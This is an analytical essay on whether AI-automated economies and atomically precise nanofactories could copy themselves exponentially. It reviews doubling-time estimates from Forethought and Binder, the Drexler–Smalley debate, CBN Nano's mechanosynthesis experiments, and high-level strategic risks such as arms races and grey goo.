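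Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a system could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own needs. That figure may be too high for a factory that copies itself, because the systems in those studies made other products and did not have to reproduce themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent would be "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

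Needing even a small share of parts from outside can keep self-copying factories from multiplying exponentially. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95 percent of a copy of itself, so each copy needs five tons of outside parts. If the only supplier can send 50 tons a year, at most ten new factories can be built each year, whether ten already exist or a thousand. The supplier can also end the growth by stopping shipments.

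Factories where robots build robots have not yet transformed industry. Fanuc planned to open one in late 1980, with about 100 staff, according to Freitas and Zachary. More than four decades later, the world's stock of industrial robots still takes years to double. This is partly because the robots in these plants assemble arms and machine parts, but the steel, chips and buildings come from elsewhere, and people work at every stage. Forecasts of an industrial explosion therefore usually treat a whole economy as the thing that copies itself.

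### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages and estimates how fast each could go. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it has less confidence in the methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches each person through a phone's camera and microphone, gives advice as they work, and replans whole factories. Forethought estimates the increase in physical output by multiplying three gains. Individual workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Firms become about three times as productive, because Forethought thinks the top firms are already that far ahead of the average. The number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 times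 today's output.

This is probably too high. Top firms are ahead partly because they have the best workers, so the first two gains overlap, and twice as many workers would need more tools and materials. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the technical series behind his essay, Binder gives a much lower estimate of the gains from better management. He estimates that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant with the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between plants, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error.

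In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and networks of factories can copy themselves. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two methods. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. (Forethought prints both figures in billions but must mean trillions, since Binder's data put the country's private buildings and equipment at about $27 trillion.)

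A simple formula gives a better idea of what that means for growth:

growth rate = (output ÷ capital) × share reinvested − wear

Here capital means buildings and equipment. Output per dollar of capital is 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year. Suppose 8 percent of the capital wears out each year. If all the output goes into new capital, the growth rate is 0.48 − 0.08, or 0.40 a year. Anything that grows at a steady rate g doubles in 0.693 ÷ g years, so the capital doubles in 1.7 years.

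| Output per dollar of capital | Share reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 20% | 0.016 | 43 years |
| 0.48 | 50% | 0.16 | 4.3 years |
| 0.48 | 100% | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 0.96 (factories twice as productive) | 100% | 0.88 | 9 months |

The top row resembles a rich country today, since Binder estimates that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. The country could reinvest more, but the extra machines would stand idle without people to run them. Robot workers matter mainly because they would make the higher reinvestment in the other rows possible.

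Forethought gets from two years to one or less by assuming that AI would make factories two to four times as productive. It expects round-the-clock operation to offset the labor costs that the figures omit. But manufacturing output includes medicines and soft drinks, which can't become machine tools, and the $5.4 excludes the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. Forethought assumes that the robot does six times the work of an American manual worker on $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and twice as well as average. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year and repay a $100,000 price in five months. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets six months from a similar calculation.) Forethought raises this to one to two years because someone has to build the robot factories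 too, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. It then halves the result, assuming that AI replaces the human thinking involved in making a robot.

Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but only after adjustments as large as the estimate itself. Forethought ends its appendix with a slower estimate, that the first doublings would probably take "on the order of a few years". It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

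Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to build robots more cheaply. It thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Some physical limit has to stop the pattern before then, so the forecast depends on where that limit is.

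The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Forethought suggests that these machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But a fruit fly eats sugar and protein that other living things have already made, much as von Neumann's machine picked up finished parts. Fruit flies are therefore evidence that something small with a brain can copy itself in days on a rich feedstock, but only weak evidence that machines could mine, refine and build a modern industry that fast.

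Forethought also checked whether robots would get that fast before sunlight limited their number. It estimated that sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as have been built, and extended the learning curves to that number. The resulting doubling time could be a few days, a few hours or less than a second. A range that wide suggests that the curves are unreliable when extended so far.

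### Binder's 402 industries

Binder's calculation accounts for the mines and power stations by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

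An invented economy with two industries shows how the method works. A machine factory uses $50 of steel a year to make $100 of machines. It contains $100 of equipment, and the steelworks that supplies it contains another $100. The two plants have to grow together, because the factory would run out of steel if it kept all the new machines for itself. The $100 of new machines therefore adds to $200 of existing equipment, and the growth rate is 50 percent a year, not the 100 percent found by counting the machine factory alone.

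For a full economy, von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. If everyone reinvests everything, total output has to cover three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs in place. A computer finds the growth rate g and the mix of industries that balance the equation.

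*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the full calculation for 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. Its main case assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost nonstop, and that there are no other new technologies. The table adds the complications one at a time.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
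|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Also with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to growth because robots would be a small part of such an economy compared with its buildings, metals and machinery. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in just over two years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

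In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder argues that growth could be faster still, because today's methods are designed around expensive human workers. An automated company doesn't need offices. It can use cheap equipment that wears out sooner, because in a fast-growing economy a machine built to last 30 years is a tiny part of all equipment for most of that time. It can also go back to methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. He estimates that such changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months, though he calls this part of the series a grab bag of uncertain effects.

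Industry-wide averages can hide a single machine that is very hard to make. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested the world might not be able to double its production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to limit overall growth, but admitted he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a larger category might be hiding the problem. An input that takes up little of the budget can still be a bottleneck, as the Manhattan Project's trouble finding electricians showed.

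### Why the first doubling takes longest

The one-year figure is for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. The United States mostly produces consumer goods and services, so it would first have to build up the industries that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* works out the fastest way to do this without reducing consumption. Binder measures progress by energy production, because every industry needs energy and energy is the slowest important sector to expand.

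If plants run as they do now, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, again in another 1.9, and a third time in another 1.5. If plants run as hard as in an emergency, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, or about four with realistic construction delays. There would be more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of what industry could spare is housing.

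These years start when machines can do all the work, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. Binder says nobody knows whether AI able to do people's cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought it would take about another three decades. AI has often beaten expectations since then, but Forethought expects it to automate physical work later than cognitive work, partly because physical tasks are more varied and people have recorded much less data about them.

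### If people still have to do one task in twenty

Binder thinks it would matter less than it seems if robots learned to do only 95 percent of the work and people still had to do the rest. If five workers in a hundred were doing the remaining work, the other 95 could join them, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. If a fifth of the work still needed people, output could grow only fivefold. At the pace of his transition model, 20-fold growth would take nine or ten years, and he expects someone to have automated the last tasks by then.

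The arithmetic works if people can learn the remaining task. Ninety-five former warehouse workers can probably learn to inspect parts, but they can't quickly become expert chipmakers. The last tasks may also be last because they are the hardest to automate, so a decade may not be enough.

Many economists expect far slower growth, because the tasks that improve most slowly, the "weak links", limit the whole economy. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, compared with a world where growth doesn't speed up. People still do some of the tasks, and more of everything else can't fully substitute for those tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their paper very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation will spread.

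Binder's estimate allows for the weakest possible link, because it assumes that no amount of machine work can replace the missing human task. His estimate is much higher than Jones and Tonetti's because he starts with 95 percent of the work automated, while they have automation spreading gradually over decades. So they disagree mostly about how fast machines will take over new tasks. That speed probably matters a great deal, since Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of American private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

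The results of other recent models also vary widely with their assumptions. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025), frictions prevent runaway growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms automate more as they collect data, and if they can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result suggests that growth would keep accelerating until something the model omits, such as a shortage of materials, limited it. Without capital accumulation, growth in the model stays finite.

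*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the theory behind earlier forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, although it too expects AI to speed up science and technology greatly. This criticism applies less to Binder's result, which doesn't need new ideas because machines keep making more machines with the methods of 2017.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The economist Ben Jones, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Machines like that made corn so cheap that farming fell from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. In the same way, automated factories could produce huge quantities of goods without adding much to gross domestic product (GDP). This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive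 GDP growth, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because making an artillery shell more cheaply doesn't reduce the damage it does.

### Slow building and slow adoption

New factories produce nothing until someone finishes building them. If r is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years, the actual rate g is the solution of

g = r × e^(−gL)

If r = 0.8, close to Binder's figure for plants running as hard as in an emergency, capital doubles in 10 months with no construction delay, 14 months with a six-month delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. If better technology made r ten times as large, capital would double in about a month without a delay, but would still take eight months with a two-year delay. Construction delays therefore matter only moderately to a forecast of yearly doubling, but a forecast of doubling in weeks requires factories that start work almost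 at once.

Most factories take one to two years to build, but construction can go much faster when the owner is in a hurry. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually rather than all at the start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that robots working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. This is plausible for an ordinary plant, but steps such as waiting for concrete to harden would limit further savings.

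People may also be slow to adopt the technology. Binder replies that this would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. The speakers in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* say that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast, with few of the expected roadblocks, but their evidence is mostly about software, which people can run on phones and computers they already own. Factories also have to fit robots into their production lines, and that has been slower for humanoids.

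Governments could also decide to slow or ban automated industry. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that refused to join it would soon be far richer than the rest. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly criticised the whole approach for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but little about how likely it is. A planner can use input-output tables to calculate how much steel a growing economy needs, but not to predict whether a robot will ever be able to do a welder's job or whether voters will let it.

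### What this would give a state

A state with such an industry could produce enormous numbers of weapons. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the whole world. If a country with a tenth of world industry doubled it every year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would overtake all the others combined in a little over three years. Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that an authoritarian state might fall behind in AI and still win the industrial race if it could build faster.

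A lack of demand would not necessarily hold such a state back. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the output of an economy that doubled so quickly, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another reader replied that countries in an arms race can use any amount of output.

Fast growth would also change when it makes sense to build weapons. Suppose a state's factories produce 100 units a year, and that output can double every year if the state reinvests all of it. If the state puts half its output into weapons from the start, output doubles only every 20 months, on Binder's figures, and after three years it is making about 174 units of weapons a year. If it makes no weapons for three years and then switches half its industry to them, it makes 400 a year. A patient state would therefore spend the early years building machine tools and power stations. These look the same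 whether it means to build houses or missiles, so rivals might have little warning before it switched.

The biggest gain would be in weapons such as drones and shells, which factories can make in large numbers from common materials. A state without nuclear weapons would also find it easier to build enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge, although it would still need to obtain uranium ore. A state would not need perfect closure for any of this, because it could trade for the parts it couldn't make. Sanctions would make that trade harder, particularly for chips.

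### Could a small group have one?

A small group doesn't control a national economy and can't wait for one to double. It might benefit from cheaper robots and tools on the open market, but it would then depend on sellers. To expand in private, it would need a compact system that could make nearly all of itself from materials that attract no attention. Nobody has built such a system. Even the design for the lunar seed weighed 100 tons, and several of its parts couldn't have been made much smaller without being redesigned.

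A self-copying factory might grow faster if it were smaller. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, an engineer describes an estimate that a full-size machine shop with human staff could copy itself in about a year. At one-fifth the size, the engineer argues, many industrial processes would run about five times as fast, although ovens and electric motors don't scale as well, and each product would weigh 1/125 as much. With round-the-clock work, the estimated doubling time falls to about five weeks.

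If that estimate were right, a 100-kilogram workshop could grow to about 135 tons in a year. But it is one person's rough estimate for a machine nobody has made, and the workshop would still need parts it couldn't make. If it could make 95 percent of itself by weight, its owners would have to buy nearly seven tons of chips, bearings and instruments, most of it in the last few months. They would also have to supply more than a hundred tons of metal and other materials, find the power to run the workshop, and hide it while it doubled in size every five weeks.

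## Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is the most detailed proposal for a factory that a small group could own and that could build copies of itself. Eric Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he tried to estimate the outer limits of what future machines could make. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he worked out the engineering and made a more cautious case, with calculations, for a smaller range of machines and materials. He says people sometimes wrongly apply criticism of the first book to the second.

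### From loose molecules to a desktop factory

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes vast numbers of molecules in a flask, where they collide at random until some react. The chemist can choose the ingredients and the temperature but can't decide which molecules meet, or where. APM would replace these random collisions with machinery. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes a mature "nanofactory", the size of a desktop or larger, that would work in roughly four steps.

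1. The factory takes in small molecules that contain common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.
2. Devices tens to hundreds of nanometres across bind the molecules and carry them along. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)
3. A device brings each reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a growing part, where the two form a chemical bond. This step is mechanosynthesis.
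4. Larger machines join the parts into blocks, and still larger machines join the blocks, until the product is big enough to pick up.

A data file would control the whole sequence, as in a 3D printer. Each tiny device would do one job, because a device shaped for one molecule works faster than an adaptable one. The factory would be general-purpose only because it contained many kinds of device.

Drexler expects atomically precise manufacturing to make products that perform at least as well as everything modern industry makes, often from different materials, though he doesn't claim that it could make every possible object. For example, a modern processor contains about a third of all the non-radioactive elements, but he thinks many are there only to suit today's manufacturing methods, and that a chip built atom by atom would need far fewer.

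Open Philanthropy lists the numerical targets in *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second and position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. A production system could double its own equipment in the same time.

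These speeds are possible in theory because the distances are so short. A conveyor that moves at 10 centimetres a second and carries molecules one nanometre apart delivers 100 million molecules a second. Drexler divides this by 100 to allow for everything else the factory has to do, which leaves a million operations a second per device. At that rate, he calculates, a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.

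The first such factory would be the hardest to build, because its parts would have to come from a machine much like it. Drexler favours a "soft" route that starts in water with machines made of biological molecules. An early machine would work like a very fine 3D printer, with a head that moves in steps of about a nanometre. It would expose a reactive spot on the product, and the right molecule would drift into place without being picked up. Engineers would use this machine to build stiffer and more capable ones, and repeat the process until they had dry factories that work with hard materials such as diamond. The "hard" route starts with microscopes that can move individual atoms, like the one IBM researchers used to spell their company's initials.

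### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, made the best-known case against Drexler. In a 2001 article that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, names his two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and a machine would need a finger for each. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, there isn't room for them all. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a finger that holds an atom by bonding to it may not release it in the right place.

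Drexler replied in an open letter, also on the Foresight Institute's site, that his machines had no such fingers and didn't need them. Enzymes don't have them either, nor do ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins. A tool can hold a molecule at one end while the molecule's stiffness keeps the reactive atoms at the other end in position. The molecule will detach from the tool if its bond to the tool breaks more easily than its new bond to the product.

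Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a factory that depended on them could make only what chemistry in water can make. Drexler said the mature factory would use neither enzymes nor water. By then they were partly arguing about different machines. None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM was feasible.

The physicist Richard Jones made a more specific objection. Molecules at room temperature constantly jostle and stick to each other, and the floppy machinery of living cells makes use of both effects. Jones didn't see how engineers could get from floppy machines to Drexler's stiff ones, though he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it more promising to start with stiff materials. Open Philanthropy was unsure how far Moriarty's doubts about the range of materials contradicted Drexler,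 who had himself proposed only a limited range.

The two official reviews were brief. The Royal Society's dismissal takes up parts of two pages in a 2004 report on nanotechnology. Its evidence was the argument between Drexler and Smalley, one paper that Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist, and it seems to address the ideas in *Engines of Creation*. The US National Academy of Sciences gave the subject four pages in a 2006 review requested by Congress. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it would not rely on them because many of the key ideas had not yet been demonstrated in experiments. It recommended funding such experiments. This was a sensible position in 2006, since showing that a machine would break no known physical law doesn't show that anyone will find a way to build it.

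### Eighteen carbon atoms

Experiments of this kind have now begun at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, acquired Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The Canadian government pays for part of the work. The research team includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have designed tools for mechanosynthesis since the early 2000s. Freitas also worked on NASA's self-copying lunar factory.

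A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a very sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures a tiny electric current that depends on the gap. The tip can also move atoms, but its end is usually irregular and can change during the work, so researchers don't know exactly what tool they are using. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that reverses the arrangement. The moving part is a silicon chip whose flat top is the building site. The team designed tall molecules that stand on the opposite surface, and each one acts as both a microscope tip and a chemical tool. In the first test, the molecules pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the chip in 27 of 28 attempts.

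Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same method to add atoms. Each tool molecule carried a pair of carbon atoms, capped with an iodine atom for protection. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a site for the carbon, and used a voltage to remove the cap. They then set the voltage to zero, so that only movement would drive the reaction, and brought the chip towards the tool. After each approach they moved the chip back, took an image, and tried again 50 trillionths of a metre closer, until the image showed a change. If the attempt had worked, the carbon pair stayed on the chip. The researchers then used another tool molecule to image the result.

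The team placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. It also added pairs to carbon already there, making chains of four atoms. It did all of this at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The table gives the results for a sequence of four steps that ends with two chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
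| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. As a result, they managed only about five steps in a row towards a chosen pattern. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom at its centre with carbon. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

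These experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. A tool can hold a reactive piece of carbon, bring it to a chosen site and release it there, and changing the tool's design can change which bond breaks. *Mechanosynthesis*, published in *Biostasis*, a cryonics publication sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, reaches much the same conclusion, that the finger problems are design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions, at least in these few reactions. Smalley was right, though, that the surrounding atoms matter. The success rate rose from 54 to 93 percent when the team covered the chip with hydrogen and opened up only the two sites it wanted to use. CBN controlled the neighbouring atoms without extra fingers by preparing them in advance.

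The work is still a long way from manufacturing. The tools have added only carbon pairs, and the longest chain has four carbon atoms. Each tool molecule works for only one reaction, and nobody has shown how to reload it. The structures lie on a surface and don't do anything yet. The company wants to sell the technology, has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, so it matters whether another laboratory can repeat the results.

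### From eighteen atoms to a kilogram

If each placement works 93 percent of the time and failures are independent, all nine placements in a pattern like the X succeed about 52 percent of the time. The four steps in the table all succeed about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent, a structure that needed 100 placements would come out right about once in 1,400 attempts.

Speed is a bigger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so placing them two at a time takes 2.5 × 10^22 placements. The table shows how long one device would need at three speeds. An hour per placement is an assumption for a microscope that has to take several images each time, and a million placements a second is Drexler's target. The last column gives the time to build a single device of the sort a nanofactory would contain, assuming it fills a cube 100 nanometres wide and contains about 100 million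 atoms.

| Speed of one device | Time to build a gram of carbon | Time to build one 100-nanometre device |
|---|---|---|
| One placement an hour | 2.9 billion billion years | 5,700 years |
| One placement a second | 790 trillion years | 19 months |
| A million placements a second | 790 million years | 50 seconds |

Even at Drexler's speed, a single device would be too slow to make anything a person could hold, so his plan depends on having a vast number of them. To build a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, the factory must make 2.5 × 10^25 placements. Each device can make 10^10 in that time, so the factory needs 2.5 × 10^15 devices. At 100 nanometres across, they would fill only 2.5 cubic centimetres, about half a teaspoon. Most of the factory's volume would go to conveyors, larger assembly machines, power and cooling.

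Chemists already make DNA strands that fold themselves into designed shapes, and Shvydun and colleagues note that one very small batch yields about a trillion copies. A few thousand such batches would contain as many objects as Drexler's factory has devices. This is a good argument for the soft route, where the parts assemble themselves all at once. But such structures are too flexible to hold a small molecule exactly where it needs to go, as Drexler says of his proposed early machines.

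On the hard route, devices would have to build more devices. Going from one device to 2.5 × 10^15 takes about 51 doublings, or six days at 10,000 seconds each, Drexler's target for a whole production system. But at an hour per placement, the first device would take longer to build than the time since people invented writing. The doubling time in *Nanosystems* is therefore almost no help in predicting when APM might arrive. That depends on how soon somebody can make the first device that works thousands or millions of times faster than a microscope, a problem CBN's papers don't address.

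Moving from very small objects to large ones also creates more places where something can fail, which Shvydun and colleagues call a huge barrier.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

Building a 100-nanometre device from pairs of carbon atoms would take about 50 million placements. If each had a 93 percent chance of success, about 3.5 million would fail, so the builder would need a way to find and correct mistakes.

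CBN's method has an advantage here because the molecules that build the structure can also image it. In one of the silicon experiments, a tool left an unwanted silicon atom on the surface. The researchers saw it and removed it in a later step, which Blue and colleagues describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

Retries could in theory help as much as they would in a robot's long job. If a failed attempt leaves the site unchanged, allowing two tries per site would raise the nine-placement success rate from 52 to 96 percent. With up to seven tries per site, a structure with 50 million placements would have about a two-in-three chance of having no mistakes. The retries would add only about 8 percent to the number of attempts, because most sites would need just one.

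But a failed attempt often does change the site. In the four-step sequence, 24 of 351 attempts failed. In nine of these, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of leaving its carbon, so a repair would have to put the hydrogen back. Other failures left shapes that the team couldn't explain. Each kind of mistake may need its own repair tool, and repairs can also fail.

Checking also takes time, and a machine that makes a million placements a second can't stop to take a picture after each one. It would need a quicker sign that a reaction had worked, or reactions that almost never fail. The 100 successes out of 100 at liquid-nitrogen temperature are encouraging, but they show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, and a fast factory might need it to be below one in a million.

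If atom placement were reliable enough, a factory could check finished blocks instead of single atoms and discard the faulty ones. At one mistake per million placements, a block that needs 1,000 placements would be perfect 99.9 percent of the time. Designers could also include spare parts so that a machine would still work if a few devices were faulty. Living cells show that error correction at this scale is possible. When a cell copies its DNA, the first pass makes a mistake roughly once in 100,000 letters, and checking and repair reduce this to about one in a billion. However, the cell uses chemistry that evolved for one kind of molecule, and atomically precise manufacturing would need something comparable for many kinds of bond.

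### What a nanofactory would give a weapons maker

A nanofactory that met Drexler's targets would remove the labor and tooling barriers for anything it could make, and instructions in the data file would replace most of the skill. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds would weigh a tonne after 28 hours, and could then make more than eight tonnes of goods a day. By comparison, an automated national economy might take a year to double.

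Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave a slower example in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Even a factory that took a day to copy itself could become a billion factories in a month. He was most worried that people would use APM to invent weapons and then produce them at this exponential rate. The factory would also speed up invention, because a designer could make, test and change a part on the spot without waiting for a supplier.

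Open Philanthropy's 2015 report, by Nick Beckstead, draws on interviews with Drexler, Phoenix and three other researchers. Beckstead guesses that the most worrying products would include new types of drones and uranium-enrichment equipment that would be much easier to make. He also says a terrorist organisation might be able to mass-produce weapons cheaply. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on global problems, goes further, suggesting that widespread access could let individuals make things as destructive as nuclear weapons, or cause catastrophic pandemics.

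A nanofactory couldn't make uranium, so it wouldn't give an individual a nuclear bomb on its own. It would also need a design to follow, so someone would still have to work out a weapon that functions. Faster prototyping would shorten only the time spent waiting for parts. The risk from individuals would be highest if a state or company developed a weapon made of common elements and the design file leaked, because anyone with a copy could make the weapon without repeating the research.

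Phoenix also feared that a country with a clear lead could multiply its weapons so fast that its rivals might attack before it finished, or demand to inspect everything it built. He thought attackers would have a large advantage because there would be so many different weapons to defend against. During the Cold War each side could roughly count the other's missiles, but in an APM arms race the numbers and types of weapon could change within days. This argument depends on the very short doubling times. If a factory took a year to copy itself, rivals would have much longer to notice and respond.

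APM could also reduce some dangers. 80,000 Hours suggests that better medicine might make people safer from pandemics, and that states might replace their most destructive weapons with precise ones that put fewer people at risk. The organization is unsure whether the overall effect would be good or bad. Drexler argues that cheap energy, clean water and materials would remove some of the reasons countries fight. He also suggests building factories that can make only a limited range of safe products.

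### Grey goo

The most famous fear about nanotechnology, known as "grey goo", is that tiny machines will escape and turn everything they can find into more of themselves. The scenario comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, but he now says it has nothing to do with the machinery he is proposing. A nanofactory would stay in one place and work only with the purified molecules it was given, so it could not escape and survive in the wild.

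Phoenix lists what someone would have to add. Each machine would need to move around, gather material from its surroundings, process it into feedstock and carry its own small computer, all while being too small to clean up easily. Each requirement is a difficult engineering problem, and a machine that met them all would have no practical use. A factory that stays in one place and receives its supplies would be much easier to design and would make more of whatever its owner wanted.

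Both men accept that a self-copying machine of this kind is physically possible, and Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make one eventually. They play down the danger because it couldn't happen by accident and because nanofactories would produce ordinary weapons well before then. Jones and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, also considered it a distant and perhaps unlikely danger.

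Supporters of APM have a reason to say this. Phoenix recalls that leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry turned against APM in the 1990s and after, partly because they worried that frightening stories would cost them funding. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and Jones, who is sceptical of Drexler's machines, had no such reason to defend them.

### How long it might take

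In 2015 Drexler didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised and focused project might build one in that time. Phoenix thought a secret government program could take as little as ten years. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone all expected it to take longer. The ten years have passed without a nanofactory. This is only weak evidence against Drexler and Phoenix, because both were describing a large, directed effort and no such effort is known. Phoenix estimated total spending aimed at APM at about $1 million a year in 2014.

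Drexler and Jones disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement on whether APM was feasible and how to pursue it, which discouraged people from trying. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. CBN's results give both explanations some support. A small company with a clear goal did something the wider field had not, which fits Drexler's explanation, but the company and its predecessor took many years to place 18 atoms, which fits Jones's.

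Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, later estimated a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and a 4 to 5 percent chance that it arrives by 2040, according to 80,000 Hours. He stressed that these were unstable guesses. More than half of the 2040 estimate came from scenarios in which AI transforms the world first. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 16 percent and the chance that the nanotechnology is feasible at 50 percent, and thought that if both were true, there was a 40 percent chance of getting it by 2040. Multiplying these gives about 3 percent. Raising the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 80 percent, while leaving the other two estimates unchanged, would give 16 percent.

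AI could help with several parts of the work. It already designs proteins, which are the natural building material for the soft route. On the hard route, a researcher has to choose a tool molecule, line it up, judge from an image whether the reaction worked, and repeat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Software like this could run many microscopes day and night. A thousand microscopes that each made one placement a minute would make 60,000 times as many placements as a single microscope that made one an hour. That would be enough to test many tools and reactions, but building one 100-nanometre device would still take about five weeks, even if all thousand microscopes could work on it at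 once.

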